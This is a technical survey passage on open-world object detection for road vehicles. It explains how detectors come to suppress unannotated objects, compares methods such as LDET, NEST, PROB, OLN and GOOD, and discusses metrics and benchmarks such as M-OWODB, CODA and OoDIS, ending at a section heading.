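Box detectors are usually trained to treat every region that the annotators did not box as background, even if it contains a real object, so they learn to report nothing there. Segmentation networks, by contrast, learn nothing from void pixels, so their training does not teach them to ignore the unknown objects there.

### One training step

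Take a training photograph of a car and a mattress in which the annotators boxed only the car. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, processes it as follows:

1. A *region proposal network* suggests boxes that may hold an object. It gives each box an *objectness* score but no class.
2. The training software compares each box with the annotated ones. For the second stage, a box with an IoU below 0.5 counts as background.
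3. One box fits the mattress perfectly. Its IoU with the car's box is 0, so its training label is "background".
4. The second stage gives this box a probability of 70% for background, 20% for car and 10% for person. The loss is −log 0.70, or 0.36.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. If background rose to 95%, the loss would fall to 0.05.

The proposal network gets a similar correction to its objectness score, so both stages learn to score the mattress low.

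*Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) shows how many objects each stage loses. The researchers trained Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector that also outlines objects, on 20 classes of COCO photographs and tested it on the other 60. They measured *average recall*, the share of objects found with up to 100 boxes per image, averaged over several thresholds for how much a box must overlap an object. Average recall was 22.9% for the proposals but only 10.9% after the second stage. It fell sharply when the researchers discarded boxes with less than 1% confidence, so many of the lost objects had a box with a very low score.

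A query-based detector has no separate proposal stage. Much like a mask network, it refines a set of queries and pairs them with annotated objects in training, but each query produces a box and a score for every class. All unpaired queries become negative examples. Many of these detectors make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. If the unpaired query on the mattress gives car a probability of 30%, the simplest loss for that prediction is −log(1 − 0.30), again 0.36, and training lowers the probability.

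Negative examples greatly outnumber positive ones. *Looking Beyond the Known* (Majee, Gangrade and Iyer, 2025) estimates that of a detector's 500 candidate regions in a typical COCO image, about 10 contain known objects and the other 490 count as background. The labels do not distinguish a mattress among those 490 from bare asphalt.

### Unknown objects with known labels

Even after this training, detectors mislabel many unknown objects as classes they know. No training set can include every kind of object that a background class would have to reject. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from detectors trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes. In pictures of elephants, clocks, scissors and wrenches, which are not among those classes, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a confidence of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported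 a cow with 0.77.

Detectors reject regions in different ways:

- Faster R-CNN adds background as an extra class, and all the probabilities add up to one.
- RetinaNet asks a separate question for each known class and should answer no to all of them. A region unlike anything in training can still get a confident yes.
- The YOLO detectors first compute an objectness score. Their designers describe it as the probability of a known object, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it is also high for many unknown ones.

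Detectors with a background class compare each known class's probability with a threshold instead of choosing the most probable class overall, because background often scores higher than the correct class even on known objects. In the example above, the mattress has a 70% probability of being background and a 20% probability of being a car. The detector would still report a car with a 5% threshold, but would report nothing with a 50% threshold.

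Dhamija and colleagues think a detector should report nothing when it encounters an unknown object. This makes sense for software that searches photographs for cows, but a car needs to detect unknown objects, such as a mattress on the road. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) points out that a detector could get the best possible result on Dhamija and colleagues' proposed score by treating every unknown object as background.

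Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open World Object Detection*, measured how unknown objects affect a detector's performance on known classes. They used mean average precision (mAP), the AuPRC averaged over the known classes. Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 81.9% to 77.1% when they added an equal number of images with unknown objects. The known objects were the same, so the drop came from false detections in the added images.

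Training for known classes also encourages this confusion. *Knowing the Unknown* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained only on people and cats. It can tell them apart by the number of legs, so it is likely to call a horse a cat.

### What happened to 15,704 unknown objects

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, traced how a query-based detector loses unknown objects. It knew the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, and the test images contained 15,704 objects from the other 60 COCO classes, including trucks, traffic lights, zebras and forks. An object can be lost in four ways:

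1. No box overlaps it with an IoU of at least 0.5.
2. Every box on it gets a known label.
3. Duplicate removal deletes its boxes. This step, called *non-maximum suppression*, deletes a box that strongly overlaps a higher-scoring one with the same label. All unknown objects share one label, so a box on one object can delete a box on another.
4. Its boxes score too low to be among the 100 that the detector keeps for each image.

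If none of this happens, the detector has found the object. Zhang and colleagues compared several versions:

| Version | Known label | Lost in the final 100 | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs for known classes only | 67.3% | – | 0% |
| With a "not known" output | 0.4% | 61.1% | 0.52% |
| Same boxes, ranking reversed | 0.4% | Not given | 37.6% |
| With a box-quality ranker | Not given | 18.7% | 43.5% |

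The first version put a box on 67.3% of the unknown objects, but it could only give them known labels. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. The other 32.7% of the unknown objects had no box, so better labels or scores could not have recovered them.

The "not known" output removed nearly all the wrong labels, yet the detector found only about 82 of the 15,704 objects. It put correctly labelled boxes on about 9,600 others but discarded them in the final selection. The remaining 38% of objects either had no suitable box or lost it in duplicate removal.

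### Why background wins the ranking

The "not known" output covers both background and unknown objects because the annotations do not separate them. The detector ranked boxes by their probability of being "not known", and the median probability was 0.84 for background and 0.69 for unknown objects.

Suppose an image has 300 background boxes left after duplicate removal, with the same median score of 0.84. The 150 boxes that score above the median are more than enough to fill the 100 available places, so an unknown object with a score of 0.69 is left out. Zhang and colleagues think that background scores higher because it resembles no known class, while an unknown object often resembles one, as a zebra resembles a horse. The score measures how little a region resembles the known classes, so it separates objects from empty background poorly.

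Reversing the ranking gives medians of 0.16 for background and 0.31 for unknown objects. This alone raised the share of unknown objects found from 0.52% to 37.6%, without changing any box. But the reversed ranking favours unknown objects that resemble known ones, so a piece of scrap that looks like nothing in the training set could still rank below the background.

The imbalance in training also inflates the "not known" score. Between 95% and 99% of the training queries had this label. To compensate, the team subtracted an amount from its logit:

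correction = 0.5 × log(π / (1 − π))

Here π is the share of training queries labelled "not known". When π is 97%, the correction is 1.74. This lowers a logit of 2 to 0.26 and the probability from 88% to 56%. In a test on held-out images, leaving out the correction reduced mAP on known classes by 7.5 points and raised the share of unknown objects found by only 0.6 points.

### Ranking boxes by how well they fit

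NEST's ranker estimates how well a box fits an object, whatever its class. For each box i, it predicts a score s_i that should equal the box's highest IoU with any annotated object. Its loss is

average of |s_i − IoU_i| over boxes with IoU_i > 0.3

A box that overlaps an annotated dog with an IoU of 0.8 but scores 0.6 adds an error of 0.2. A box on the unannotated mattress has an IoU of 0 and is left out of the loss, so this loss does not train the ranker to score it low. *Exploring Transformers for Open-world Instance Segmentation* (2023) attributes the same advantage to OLN, a proposal network that learns only from positive examples.

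Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.3 by hiding the labels of five known classes during training and testing whether the detector could still find those objects. It found 60.4% of them with a cut-off of zero and more than 70% with 0.3. With a cut-off of zero, a box on a hidden object counts as bad if it slightly overlaps an annotated object, so the ranker learns to score it low. If the cut-off is too high, the ranker is never trained on low targets and gives background a score close to the cut-off.

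Adding the ranker lowered mAP on known classes only slightly, from 63.3% for the version that had only known outputs to 62.4%. Part of NEST's advantage over other detectors comes from reporting more unknown boxes. In a separate comparison where both detectors reported the same number of unknown boxes, NEST found 1.2 to 1.4 times as many unknown objects as RandBox, the detector it builds on. The share of unknown objects found also doesn't account for false alarms, which need a separate measure.

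### Pseudo-labels for unannotated regions

Another remedy is to guess which background regions contain objects and train on the guesses, called *pseudo-labels*. Joseph and colleagues did this in ORE, an early open-world detector. During training, ORE takes the proposals that overlap no annotated object and labels the few with the highest objectness scores "unknown". It also trains the detector so that the features of each class form a separate cluster, and uses an energy score to separate known from unknown objects.

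Faster R-CNN labelled unknown objects as known classes 13,396 times in the main test. Pseudo-labels and clustering reduced this to 12,064, and adding the energy score reduced it to 8,234. Most of the improvement depended on the energy score, which was calibrated on a small set of images with labelled unknown objects.

Pseudo-labels rely on a proposal network that has already learned to suppress unannotated objects, so the objects it suppresses most are the least likely to get a label. Lv and colleagues add that the method can only discover classes that appear unlabelled in the training images, and that it often mistakes background for objects. In the LDET experiments on 60 new classes, a simple version of pseudo-labelling left average recall almost unchanged, at 10.7% compared with 10.9%.

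It is also unclear what should count as an object. *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection* (2022) discusses whether a car's tyres should. A 60 by 60 pixel tyre inside a 400 by 150 pixel car box has an IoU of only 6% with that box. The version of pseudo-labelling in the LDET experiments treats every region with an IoU below 50% as background, so it could label the tyre as a separate object.

Majee and colleagues choose pseudo-labels more carefully. They remove regions with low objectness and set aside those least like the known objects as probable background. From the rest, they select up to 10 regions per image that differ from both the known objects and this background. They report finding about 2.4 times as many unknown objects as leading methods, but acknowledge that the labels may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues left this method out of their comparison because its public code can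 keep up to 10,000 boxes per image instead of 100.

### LDET and erased backgrounds

LDET, the method introduced in *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World*, removes unannotated objects from the training images instead of trying to label them:

1. Cut a random patch out of the photograph, one eighth of its width and height.
2. Enlarge the patch to the size of the whole photograph and use it as the new background.
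3. Paste the annotated objects onto it in their original positions.
4. Smooth the edges so that the network can't recognise objects by their cut outlines.

The patch covers only 1/64 of the original area, so it is unlikely to contain a complete object. If it does, enlarging the patch makes the object look very different. The negative examples are therefore much more likely to be real background.

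The resulting images look unnatural, and a detector trained only on them had an average recall of 4.3% on the 60 new classes. LDET therefore trains the box detector on the artificial images and trains the part that outlines objects on the original photographs. The outlining part is trained only on annotated objects, so it does not train the network to suppress unannotated ones. Both parts share a feature network, which helps the detector work on real photographs.

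With this combination, average recall rose from 10.9% to 30.8% overall and from 28.6% to 67.2% for elephants. Objects that look unlike any known class remained difficult, with recall for skis rising only from 1.2% to 8.1%. Removing false negatives lets the detector use what it has learned about known objects, but it does not teach it what skis look like.

### Probabilistic objectness in PROB

PROB, a query-based detector from 2023, does not need pseudo-labels or examples of background. As Majee and colleagues describe it, PROB models objectness with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of query features, so a query near the centre is likely to be an object. With one feature and a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood relative to the centre is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. A mattress can therefore get a high objectness score if its features resemble those of objects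 in general.

In practice, many other regions also score high. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DualMem*, checked what PROB's "unknown" boxes contained, using the same 20 known classes, and did the same for OW-DETR, which makes pseudo-labels from regions that strongly activate the network:

| Content of the "unknown" boxes | PROB | OW-DETR |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Background | 46.3% | 66.9% |
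| Known object | 23.9% | 18.7% |
| Unclear | 20.8% | 12.3% |

Some of the background boxes may contain real objects, because COCO does not label everything. But nearly a quarter of PROB's "unknown" boxes were on known objects, so incomplete labels can't explain all the errors.

The team also tested how well PROB's objectness score separates unknown objects from background. Given one random box of each kind, the object has the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier using the full query features reached 91%. It was trained on labelled examples of the unknown classes, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but it shows that the features contain information that the score loses.

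DualMem uses a separate vision model to filter the boxes after detection. It compares each "unknown" box with stored examples of unknown objects and background. On three detectors, it removed 45% to 66% of the background boxes, while recall of unknown objects fell by at most 3.4 points. Developers need labelled examples of unknown objects to build and calibrate the filter, and these are hard to collect for rare road hazards.

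### Background models built from concepts

Lv and colleagues try to describe the background well enough to notice what does not belong to it. Their detector, IPOW, splits the features of each region into three parts:

region features = distinctive part + shared part + background part

The distinctive part separates known classes from each other. The shared part records attributes common to several classes, such as wheels or four legs. An unknown object may also have these attributes, many of which come from a language model. The background part describes the surrounding scene, and IPOW treats a region that does not fit the scene as a possible unknown object.

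The shared part also helps correct wrong labels. A known object should show all the shared attributes of its class, while an unknown one shows only some. A horse mislabelled as a cat would have four legs but lack other cat attributes, so IPOW can change its label to "unknown".

A background model learns from regions outside the annotated boxes, so it may learn to treat unannotated objects as background. It may also mistake fresh snow or an unfamiliar road surface for an unknown object, as anomaly segmentation methods can.

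### Evidence from road scenes

NEST's figures, like nearly all the measurements above, come from everyday photographs. Road scenes could make the problem worse, for example because distant obstacles are small. Even with LDET, average recall for new classes in COCO was 19% for small objects and 45% for large ones.

The LDET experiments include a test on driving data. The team trained detectors on the eight Cityscapes classes of people and vehicles, then tested them on 35 classes in the Mapillary Vistas street scenes, including animals, bins and mailboxes:

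| Training | Average recall | Recall at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Mask R-CNN | 11.1% | 20.2% |
| With pseudo-labels | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| LDET | 14.0% | 28.0% |

LDET did better with the same annotations, which supports the claim that treating unannotated objects as background makes detectors miss them. But its gain in average recall was only 3 points, compared with 20 on everyday photographs. The team attributes the weaker results to having only eight classes to learn from. In one Cityscapes image, LDET found a baby carriage but missed a dog, probably because none of the eight classes resembles a dog. The figures also include known classes and the effect of moving to a different dataset, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from missing unknown objects.

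The choice of unknown classes also affects the result. *SalienDet* (2023) describes a driving test in which cars and pedestrians are known, while buses, trucks, motorcycles, barriers and traffic cones are unknown. A detector may draw a box around a bus but give it the wrong label, because buses resemble cars. Traffic cones don't look like cars, and the detector's training images may contain many unannotated cones that were treated as background.

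Lost cargo rarely appears in training images, so detectors have less chance to learn directly to treat it as background. Bears may show this effect in the COCO experiments, where standard Mask R-CNN recalled 78.6% of them without learning the class, slightly more than LDET's 76.5%. The team suggests that the training images may have contained no unannotated bears, or that bears resemble known animals such as dogs and horses. A mattress on a motorway would probably also be absent from the training images, but it probably wouldn't resemble a known class.

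## Measuring how many unknown objects a detector finds

Counting the unknown objects a detector finds requires test images with boxes drawn around those objects. Most researchers take a dataset with many labelled classes, hide the labels of some classes during training and restore them for the test.

### Four tasks and 80 classes

Joseph and colleagues set the usual protocol in the paper that introduced ORE. They gave an open-world detector two jobs. It must report objects of classes it has not learned as "unknown", and it must learn those classes later, once a person has labelled examples. Their benchmark, now called M-OWODB, divides the 80 COCO classes into four tasks of 20:

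1. In Task 1, the detector learns the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, which include person, car, bus and horse. The other 60 classes are unknown.
2. The test images have boxes for all 80 classes. The detector should name the known objects and label the rest "unknown".
3. Task 2 adds 20 classes, including truck, elephant and suitcase. The new training images have boxes for these classes only, so the detector tends to forget the old ones. A short round of training on a small set with old and new classes counters this.
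4. Tasks 3 and 4 repeat the process. After Task 4, no unknown classes remain.

The original idea was for a person to look through the detector's "unknown" boxes and pick out the classes worth learning. The benchmark skips this step and supplies labels for the next 20 classes, whether or not the detector found any of them.

The later tasks show how much accuracy a detector loses as it learns new classes. NEST's mAP on the first 20 classes falls from 62.4% to 56.4% after Task 2, and its mAP over all 80 classes is 37.9% after Task 4. A car manufacturer that keeps its training data can retrain on all of it at once instead, so the Task 1 results matter more for vehicles.

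A second benchmark, S-OWODB, puts related classes in the same task. Its first task contains people, all the animals and all the vehicles, so the test has no unknown trucks that resemble known cars. NEST found 43.5% of the unknown objects in Task 1 of M-OWODB but only 30.8% in Task 1 of S-OWODB. OrthogonalDet, an earlier detector, found 24.6% in both, so the effect of similar classes depends on the method.

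Pershouse, Miller and colleagues (2023) point out in *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* that ORE conflicts with the premise of the task by calibrating its energy score on labelled unknown objects. ORE also continues to train on the calibration images. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that without this extra training, ORE's mAP on known classes fell from 58.5% to 54.0%, and ORE labelled many known objects "unknown".

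### Unknown recall, wilderness impact and absolute open-set error

Suppose a test set contains 50 known and 20 unknown objects. A detector returns 114 boxes, with at most one on each object:

| Label on the box | Known object, correct class | Unknown object | Any other error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A known class | 40 | 4 | 10 | 54 |
| "Unknown" | – | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The other 10 unknown objects get no box. *Unknown recall* is the share of unknown objects that overlap an "unknown" box with an IoU of at least 0.5:

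unknown recall = 6 / 20 = 30%

*Absolute open-set error* is the number of unknown objects that the detector labels as a known class, which is 4 here. Because it is a count rather than a rate, it can be used to compare two detectors only on the same test set.

*Wilderness impact* measures how much unknown objects lower the precision of the known labels. Testers usually calculate it at the threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects, as in this example:

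wilderness impact = precision without unknown objects / precision with them − 1 = (40/50) / (40/54) − 1 = 0.08

Lower values are better for both error measures, but a detector that reports nothing on unknown objects gets a perfect zero on each. *Open-set object detection* (2024) also criticises both for using fixed confidence thresholds, which hide the trade-off between precision and recall.

None of the three measures includes the 54 stray "unknown" boxes, so all three results would stay the same if there were 5,400. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) already had this gap, since it counted a box that matched no object as a false positive only if the box had a known label.

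The survey *Open World Object Detection* (2024) lists two further measures that separate finding an object from labelling it. *Unknown detection recall* is the share of unknown objects that get a box with any label, which is 10 out of 20 in the example. *Unknown detection precision* is the share of those boxed objects that get the correct label, which is 6 out of 10. Although it is called precision, it also leaves out the 54 stray boxes.

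### From 5% to 43.5% on M-OWODB

The table shows published results for Task 1 of M-OWODB. CROWD is the pseudo-labelling method by Majee and colleagues.

| Detector | Unknown recall | Wilderness impact | Absolute open-set error | Known mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORE (2021) | 4.9% | 0.062 | 10,459 | 56.0% |
| OW-DETR (2022) | 7.5% | 0.057 | 10,240 | 59.2% |
| PROB (2023) | 19.4% | 0.057 | 5,195 | 59.5% |
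| RandBox (2023) | 10.6% | 0.024 | 4,498 | 61.8% |
| OrthogonalDet (2024) | 24.6% | 0.030 | 4,148 | 61.3% |
| CROWD (2025) | 57.9% | 0.038 | 3,823 | 61.7% |
| NEST (2026) | 43.5% | Not given | 4,376 | 62.4% |

Recall on unknown objects has risen almost ninefold from ORE to NEST, with no loss of accuracy on known classes. The error measures rank the detectors differently. RandBox has the lowest wilderness impact in the table, but it finds only about one unknown object in ten.

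CROWD's 57.9% is not comparable with the other results, because its public code does not keep to the usual limit of 100 boxes per image. Zhang and colleagues, who built NEST, point out that a dense grid of boxes labelled "unknown" would find almost every unknown object.

Even with a limit of 100 boxes, a detector can raise its recall by returning more "unknown" boxes. Zhang and colleagues tested this on R-OWODB, their version of the benchmark with randomly ordered classes. In Task 1, NEST found 42.5% of the unknown objects and OrthogonalDet found 14.4%. OrthogonalDet averaged 12.1 "unknown" boxes per image. When the team limited NEST to the same number, its recall fell to 20.7%, so more than three quarters of its lead in that task came from extra boxes. In Task 3, OrthogonalDet averaged 53.1 such boxes per image. Limited to that number, NEST kept most of its lead, with 37.2% against 22.8%.

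### The contents of the "unknown" boxes

Xiao and colleagues examined the boxes that recall leaves out. For their DualMem study, they sorted every "unknown" box by its overlap with the annotations:

- An IoU of at least 0.5 with an unknown object makes the box correct.
- Otherwise, an IoU of at least 0.5 with a known object makes it a mislabelled known object.
- An IoU below 0.3 with every annotated object makes it background.
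- Anything else is unclear.

These rules produced the earlier breakdown of PROB's boxes in Task 1, nearly half of which were background. HypOW, another open-world detector, had nearly the same distribution. The share of correct boxes shrinks as a detector learns more classes and fewer unknown objects remain. For PROB, it fell from 9.1% in Task 1 to 2.0% in Task 3. In Task 4, when no unknown classes remained, a third of PROB's "unknown" boxes lay on known objects.

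PROB produced 7.35 background boxes per image, which implies about 16 "unknown" boxes in total, of which between one and two were correct. OW-DETR produced 2.83, but it found only 2% of the unknown objects in this test. A false alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without the recall at the same setting.

### How much missing annotations matter

Zhang and colleagues say that open-world studies report recall because some objects lack annotations. A measure based on precision would count a box on an unannotated object as an error.

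New annotations allow a rough estimate of the effect. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several people search the 5,000 COCO validation images, which Xiao's team also used, for every object of COCO's own classes. They found 16,219 missing boxes, or 3.2 per image. Most were small or ambiguous, and only 2,685 remained when the team required a height of at least 40 pixels and stronger agreement on the class.

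If PROB had put one box on each of these unannotated objects, about 4 of its 7.35 background boxes per image would still be unexplained. At PROB's actual recall of about 22%, the unannotated objects would account for only 0.7 boxes per image, about a tenth of the total. This estimate is rough because several boxes can fall on one object and some of the unannotated objects belong to known classes. Missing annotations also inflate measured recall, because detectors would often miss the same objects that annotators overlook.

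The re-annotation does not cover objects outside COCO's 80 classes, such as lamps, windows and shoes. PROB may have boxed many of these, and whether those boxes count as errors depends on what the detector is for. *Open World Object Detection in the Era of Foundation Models* (2023) avoids the question by counting only the hidden classes as unknown objects. It calls unknown recall "inherently flawed" because that metric ignores wrong predictions. Its benchmark uses five datasets from practical applications, treating the more common half of the classes as known and hiding the rarer half.

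*Open-set object detection* recommends *unknown average precision*, the AuPRC for "unknown" boxes. This measure penalises stray boxes, but it is only as reliable as the annotations. For a vehicle's detector, a person can check a random sample of the boxes that match no annotation and record how many contain an object, which takes far less work than annotating every object.

### Detectors that have seen the "unknown" classes

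Another dispute is about what a detector learned before the test. Several methods use models trained on much broader data. SKDF, for example, learns from the detections of GLIP, a model that finds objects named in a text prompt. SKDF's developers prompted GLIP with the class names of LVIS, a dataset with many more classes than COCO. The detector may therefore have already learned about objects that are labelled unknown in the benchmark.

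In *Beyond Flat Unknown Labels in Open-World Object Detection*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2025) criticize text-guided detectors for relying on an uncontrolled vocabulary from their earlier training. These detectors also need a prompt, but nobody can name an unknown object in advance.

However, strict separation is hard to achieve. NEST starts from a network trained on ImageNet, a photo collection whose categories include zebras, which are among the unknown classes in M-OWODB. NEST's developers did not give it boxes or names for the unknown classes, but the network it starts from had already learned from images of at least one of them.

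Having mattresses in the training data helps a car detect them on the road, but it causes a problem when a tester uses the detector's score on mattresses to predict its performance on objects that are in neither the training data nor the test. A benchmark of common animals and furniture may therefore overstate how well the detector handles a strange piece of scrap.

### Hidden classes and real corner cases on the road

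A tester can split a driving dataset the same way as COCO, as in the SalienDet test described earlier. Such a test uses cameras and distances suited to driving, but its unknown objects are ordinary road users and equipment, not lost cargo.

The annotations also need checking before anyone calculates precision. Penquitt and colleagues found that 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI, an older driving dataset, had no box. Their count included regions that the original annotators had marked as "don't care". The figure for Cityscapes was 11.1%.

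CODA, released in 2022, collects unusual objects that drivers actually met. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, list its three parts, which come from existing driving datasets:

| Source | Images | Boxed objects |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 309 | 399 |
| nuScenes | 134 | 1,125 |
| ONCE | 1,057 | 4,413 |

CODA's developers judged about 90% of these objects to be novel. Nekrasov and colleagues consider many of them fairly similar to familiar classes and comparatively common on roads. CODA is therefore a realistic test of finding ordinary objects missing from a detector's class list, but a weaker test of finding very strange ones.

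### Boxes and masks in OoDIS

To test detectors on stranger objects, Nekrasov and colleagues added a separate mask and box for each object in the test images of RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost & Found. The resulting benchmark, OoDIS, has 787 test images. Separate labels matter most for herds and flocks, where one connected patch can contain several animals. In RoadAnomaly21, labeling objects separately turned 262 connected patches into 739 objects.

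OoDIS scores average precision at ten IoU requirements from 50% to 95% and takes the mean. This gives small objects the same weight as large ones and penalises false alarms. The benchmark also reports average recall with up to 100 predictions per image, and the number of predictions. The results for boxes are:

| Method | Average precision | Average recall | Predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
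| UGainS | 11.1% | 41.5% | 12.4 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 1.2% | 19.5% | 9.7 |
| U3HS | 0.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 |

UGainS seems to have passable recall but poor precision. Its average precision for masks was 25.2%. A small error at the edge of an object changes a box more than a mask, which may explain part of the difference between the box and mask results. In the mask test, UGainS scored 34.4% on objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels and 8.5% on smaller ones.

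### Synthetic outliers in street scenes

These three methods started as segmentation networks. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, instead trained box detectors on artificial unknown objects, a form of outlier exposure. Their method, SynOE-OD, works as follows:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street.
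2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints them into driving photographs, either in place of a known object or on free road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that takes text prompts, checks each result. It tightens the box around a good object. If the generator has painted another car instead of a penguin, the software restores the original image. If it finds no object, the software discards the box.
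4. The detector trains on the edited images with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

The main training set has 10,702 images with 82,197 known and 15,604 artificial objects. On OoDIS, the best versions reached an average precision of 57.6% on the obstacle images, 29.4% on RoadAnomaly21 and 39.2% on Fishyscapes. Grounding DINO, prompted without this training, reached 48.5%, 22.7% and 22.7%.

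Ilyas and colleagues also counted individual detections. They compared one version of SynOE-OD with a detector trained only on known classes, whose boxes they all relabelled "unknown", and with VOS, which trains on artificial outliers in feature space. The precision figures follow from their counts:

| Test set | Method | Found | Missed | False boxes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
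| RoadObstacle21 | Known classes only | 142 | 415 | 144 | 25.5% | 50% |
| | VOS | 16 | 541 | 17 | 2.9% | 48% |
| | SynOE-OD | 474 | 83 | 471 | 85.2% | 50% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Known classes only | 445 | 286 | 6,772 | 60.9% | 6% |
| | VOS | 291 | 440 | 2,359 | 39.8% | 11% |
| | SynOE-OD | 419 | 312 | 1,222 | 57.3% | 26% |

On RoadAnomaly21, recall alone would favour the detector not trained to handle unknown objects, even though it produced 68 false boxes per image, compared with 12 for SynOE-OD. On the obstacle images, SynOE-OD found more than three times as many objects as the other detector at the same precision. Half of its boxes were still false, about 1.1 per image, and OoDIS does not score the area outside the road in these images.

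The gain came with a small drop in average precision on known classes, from 40.8% to 38.8%. The largest losses were for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points). With a quarter of the artificial objects, the detector kept most of its ability to find unknown objects and lost only 0.4 points on known classes.

The team checked whether SynOE-OD merely recognised objects from its own list. Twenty of the 90 kinds also occur in the test sets. Removing them lowered this detector's average precision by at most 1.5 points, so it does not depend on exact matches. But its network had already been trained on COCO, which includes sheep, elephants and suitcases. That training can't explain the whole result, since the comparison detector without artificial objects did far worse on the obstacle images. The experiment does not show how SynOE-OD would handle objects absent from both its list and COCO.

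### Numbers to ask for

A tester should ask for these results at the threshold the vehicle will use:

- **Unknown recall by object size and distance**, with the number of "unknown" boxes per image. Recall without the number of boxes should carry no weight.
- **The share of "unknown" boxes that contain an unknown object**, after a person has checked a sample of those that match no annotation.
- **False "unknown" boxes per hour of ordinary driving.** At ten images per second, 1.1 false boxes per image would amount to about 40,000 an hour before tracking.
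- **Confusion in both directions:** unknown objects with a known label, and known objects labelled "unknown". A pedestrian in the second group may lose the special treatment that a planner gives to people.
- **Accuracy for each known class before and after adding the "unknown" label**, because an average can hide losses on rare classes such as bicycles.
- **All the data used in training**, including data behind any pretrained model, and a separate recall figure for objects that do not appear in it.

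## Finding objects without naming their class

An open-world detector has to decide whether a box contains an object and whether that object belongs to a known class. Many of the errors counted so far come from the second decision, such as trucks labelled as cars and people labelled "unknown". A planner can often work without the second decision, because braking for a mattress or steering around it requires the mattress's position, size and speed, which do not depend on its class.

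*Class-agnostic localization* finds objects without assigning them a class. It works best alongside an ordinary detector, because knowing an object's class helps predict what it will do. For example, Zhang and colleagues note that an unfamiliar zebra may start to move, while a fallen tree will not.

### The Object Localization Network

The simplest class-agnostic detector merges the known classes into one class, "object". It still learns to separate objects from background, so it learns to suppress objects that the annotators left out. *Learning Open-World Object Proposals without Learning to Classify* (Kim, Lin and colleagues, 2021) removes the classifier that separates objects from background. Its Object Localization Network (OLN) instead predicts how well a box fits an object, an idea that NEST's ranker also uses.

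OLN has the same two stages as Faster R-CNN and is the same size:

1. At each position in the image, the first stage proposes a box and predicts the position's *centerness*, which measures how close it is to the middle of an object.
2. The second stage adjusts the best boxes and predicts each one's IoU with an annotated object.
3. The final score is √(centerness × IoU).

Centerness depends on the distances from the position to the left, right, top and bottom edges of the object:

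centerness = √(min(left, right) / max(left, right) × min(top, bottom) / max(top, bottom))

A position 30 pixels from the left edge of a box, 60 from the right and halfway down has a centerness of √0.5, or 0.71. If the predicted IoU is 0.80, the box scores 0.75. The first stage trains only on boxes that overlap an annotated object with an IoU above 0.3, the same cut-off as in NEST.

Kim and colleagues trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and measured average recall on the other 60 COCO classes:

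| Version | Up to 10 boxes | Up to 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN with a single "object" class | 11.7% | 25.5% |
| The same, with unannotated objects kept out of the background examples | 13.3% | 28.7% |
| OLN | 17.7% | 32.7% |
| OLN with a classifier added to the second stage | 13.4% | 27.3% |
| OLN with classifiers in both stages | 13.3% | 26.5% |

The second version used the true boxes of the unseen classes, which a developer would not have, but it still closed less than half of the gap to OLN. False background labels therefore explain only part of the problem. The classifier also seems to overfit to the appearance of the 20 known classes.

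To count stray boxes as well, the team annotated every object in 109 images from a robotics dataset. OLN's average precision on these images was 24.6%, compared with 10.7% for Faster R-CNN, so its advantage does not come only from boxing more of the image. It sometimes boxed parts of an object as if they were whole objects, such as the handle and head of a cleaning brush. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2022) argues that OLN still has a hidden bias because it learns only from objects of known classes.

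### Depth and surface normals in GOOD

A detector trained on photographs of cars will probably find trucks but not sandwiches, because it relies on appearance. Huang, Geiger and Zhang (2022), in *GOOD*, reduce this dependence with maps of depth and of *surface normals*, the directions that surfaces face. These maps contain shapes but almost no colour or texture. The method works as follows:

1. A pretrained model estimates depth and surface normals from each ordinary photograph.
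2. An OLN trains on these maps, using the boxes of the known classes.
3. This OLN searches the training images for further objects. The best one to three boxes per image that do not overlap a known object become pseudo-labels.
4. A second OLN trains on the photographs, using both the annotated boxes and the pseudo-labels.

Only the second OLN runs after training, so the method adds no depth estimation in use. The table shows average recall on unseen COCO classes with up to 100 boxes:

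| Training | 20 known classes | Only people known |
|---|---|---|
| OLN | 33.2% | 16.5% |
| OLN with pseudo-labels from photographs | 37.4% | 18.7% |
| GOOD, with depth and normals | 39.3% | 25.9% |

With 20 known classes, pseudo-labels from photographs already provide most of the gain, but geometry helps much more when people are the only known class. A driving detector with eight classes of people and vehicles might therefore benefit from geometry, though the team tested on general photographs, not on lost cargo.

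A network trained on depth is probably weak at finding distant obstacles, which look small in an image. With five boxes per image, its average recall for small unseen objects was 2.4%, compared with 5.4% for a network trained on photographs. For large objects, the depth network had the higher recall, at 31.6% compared with 21.8%.

### Choosing obstacles among SAM's regions

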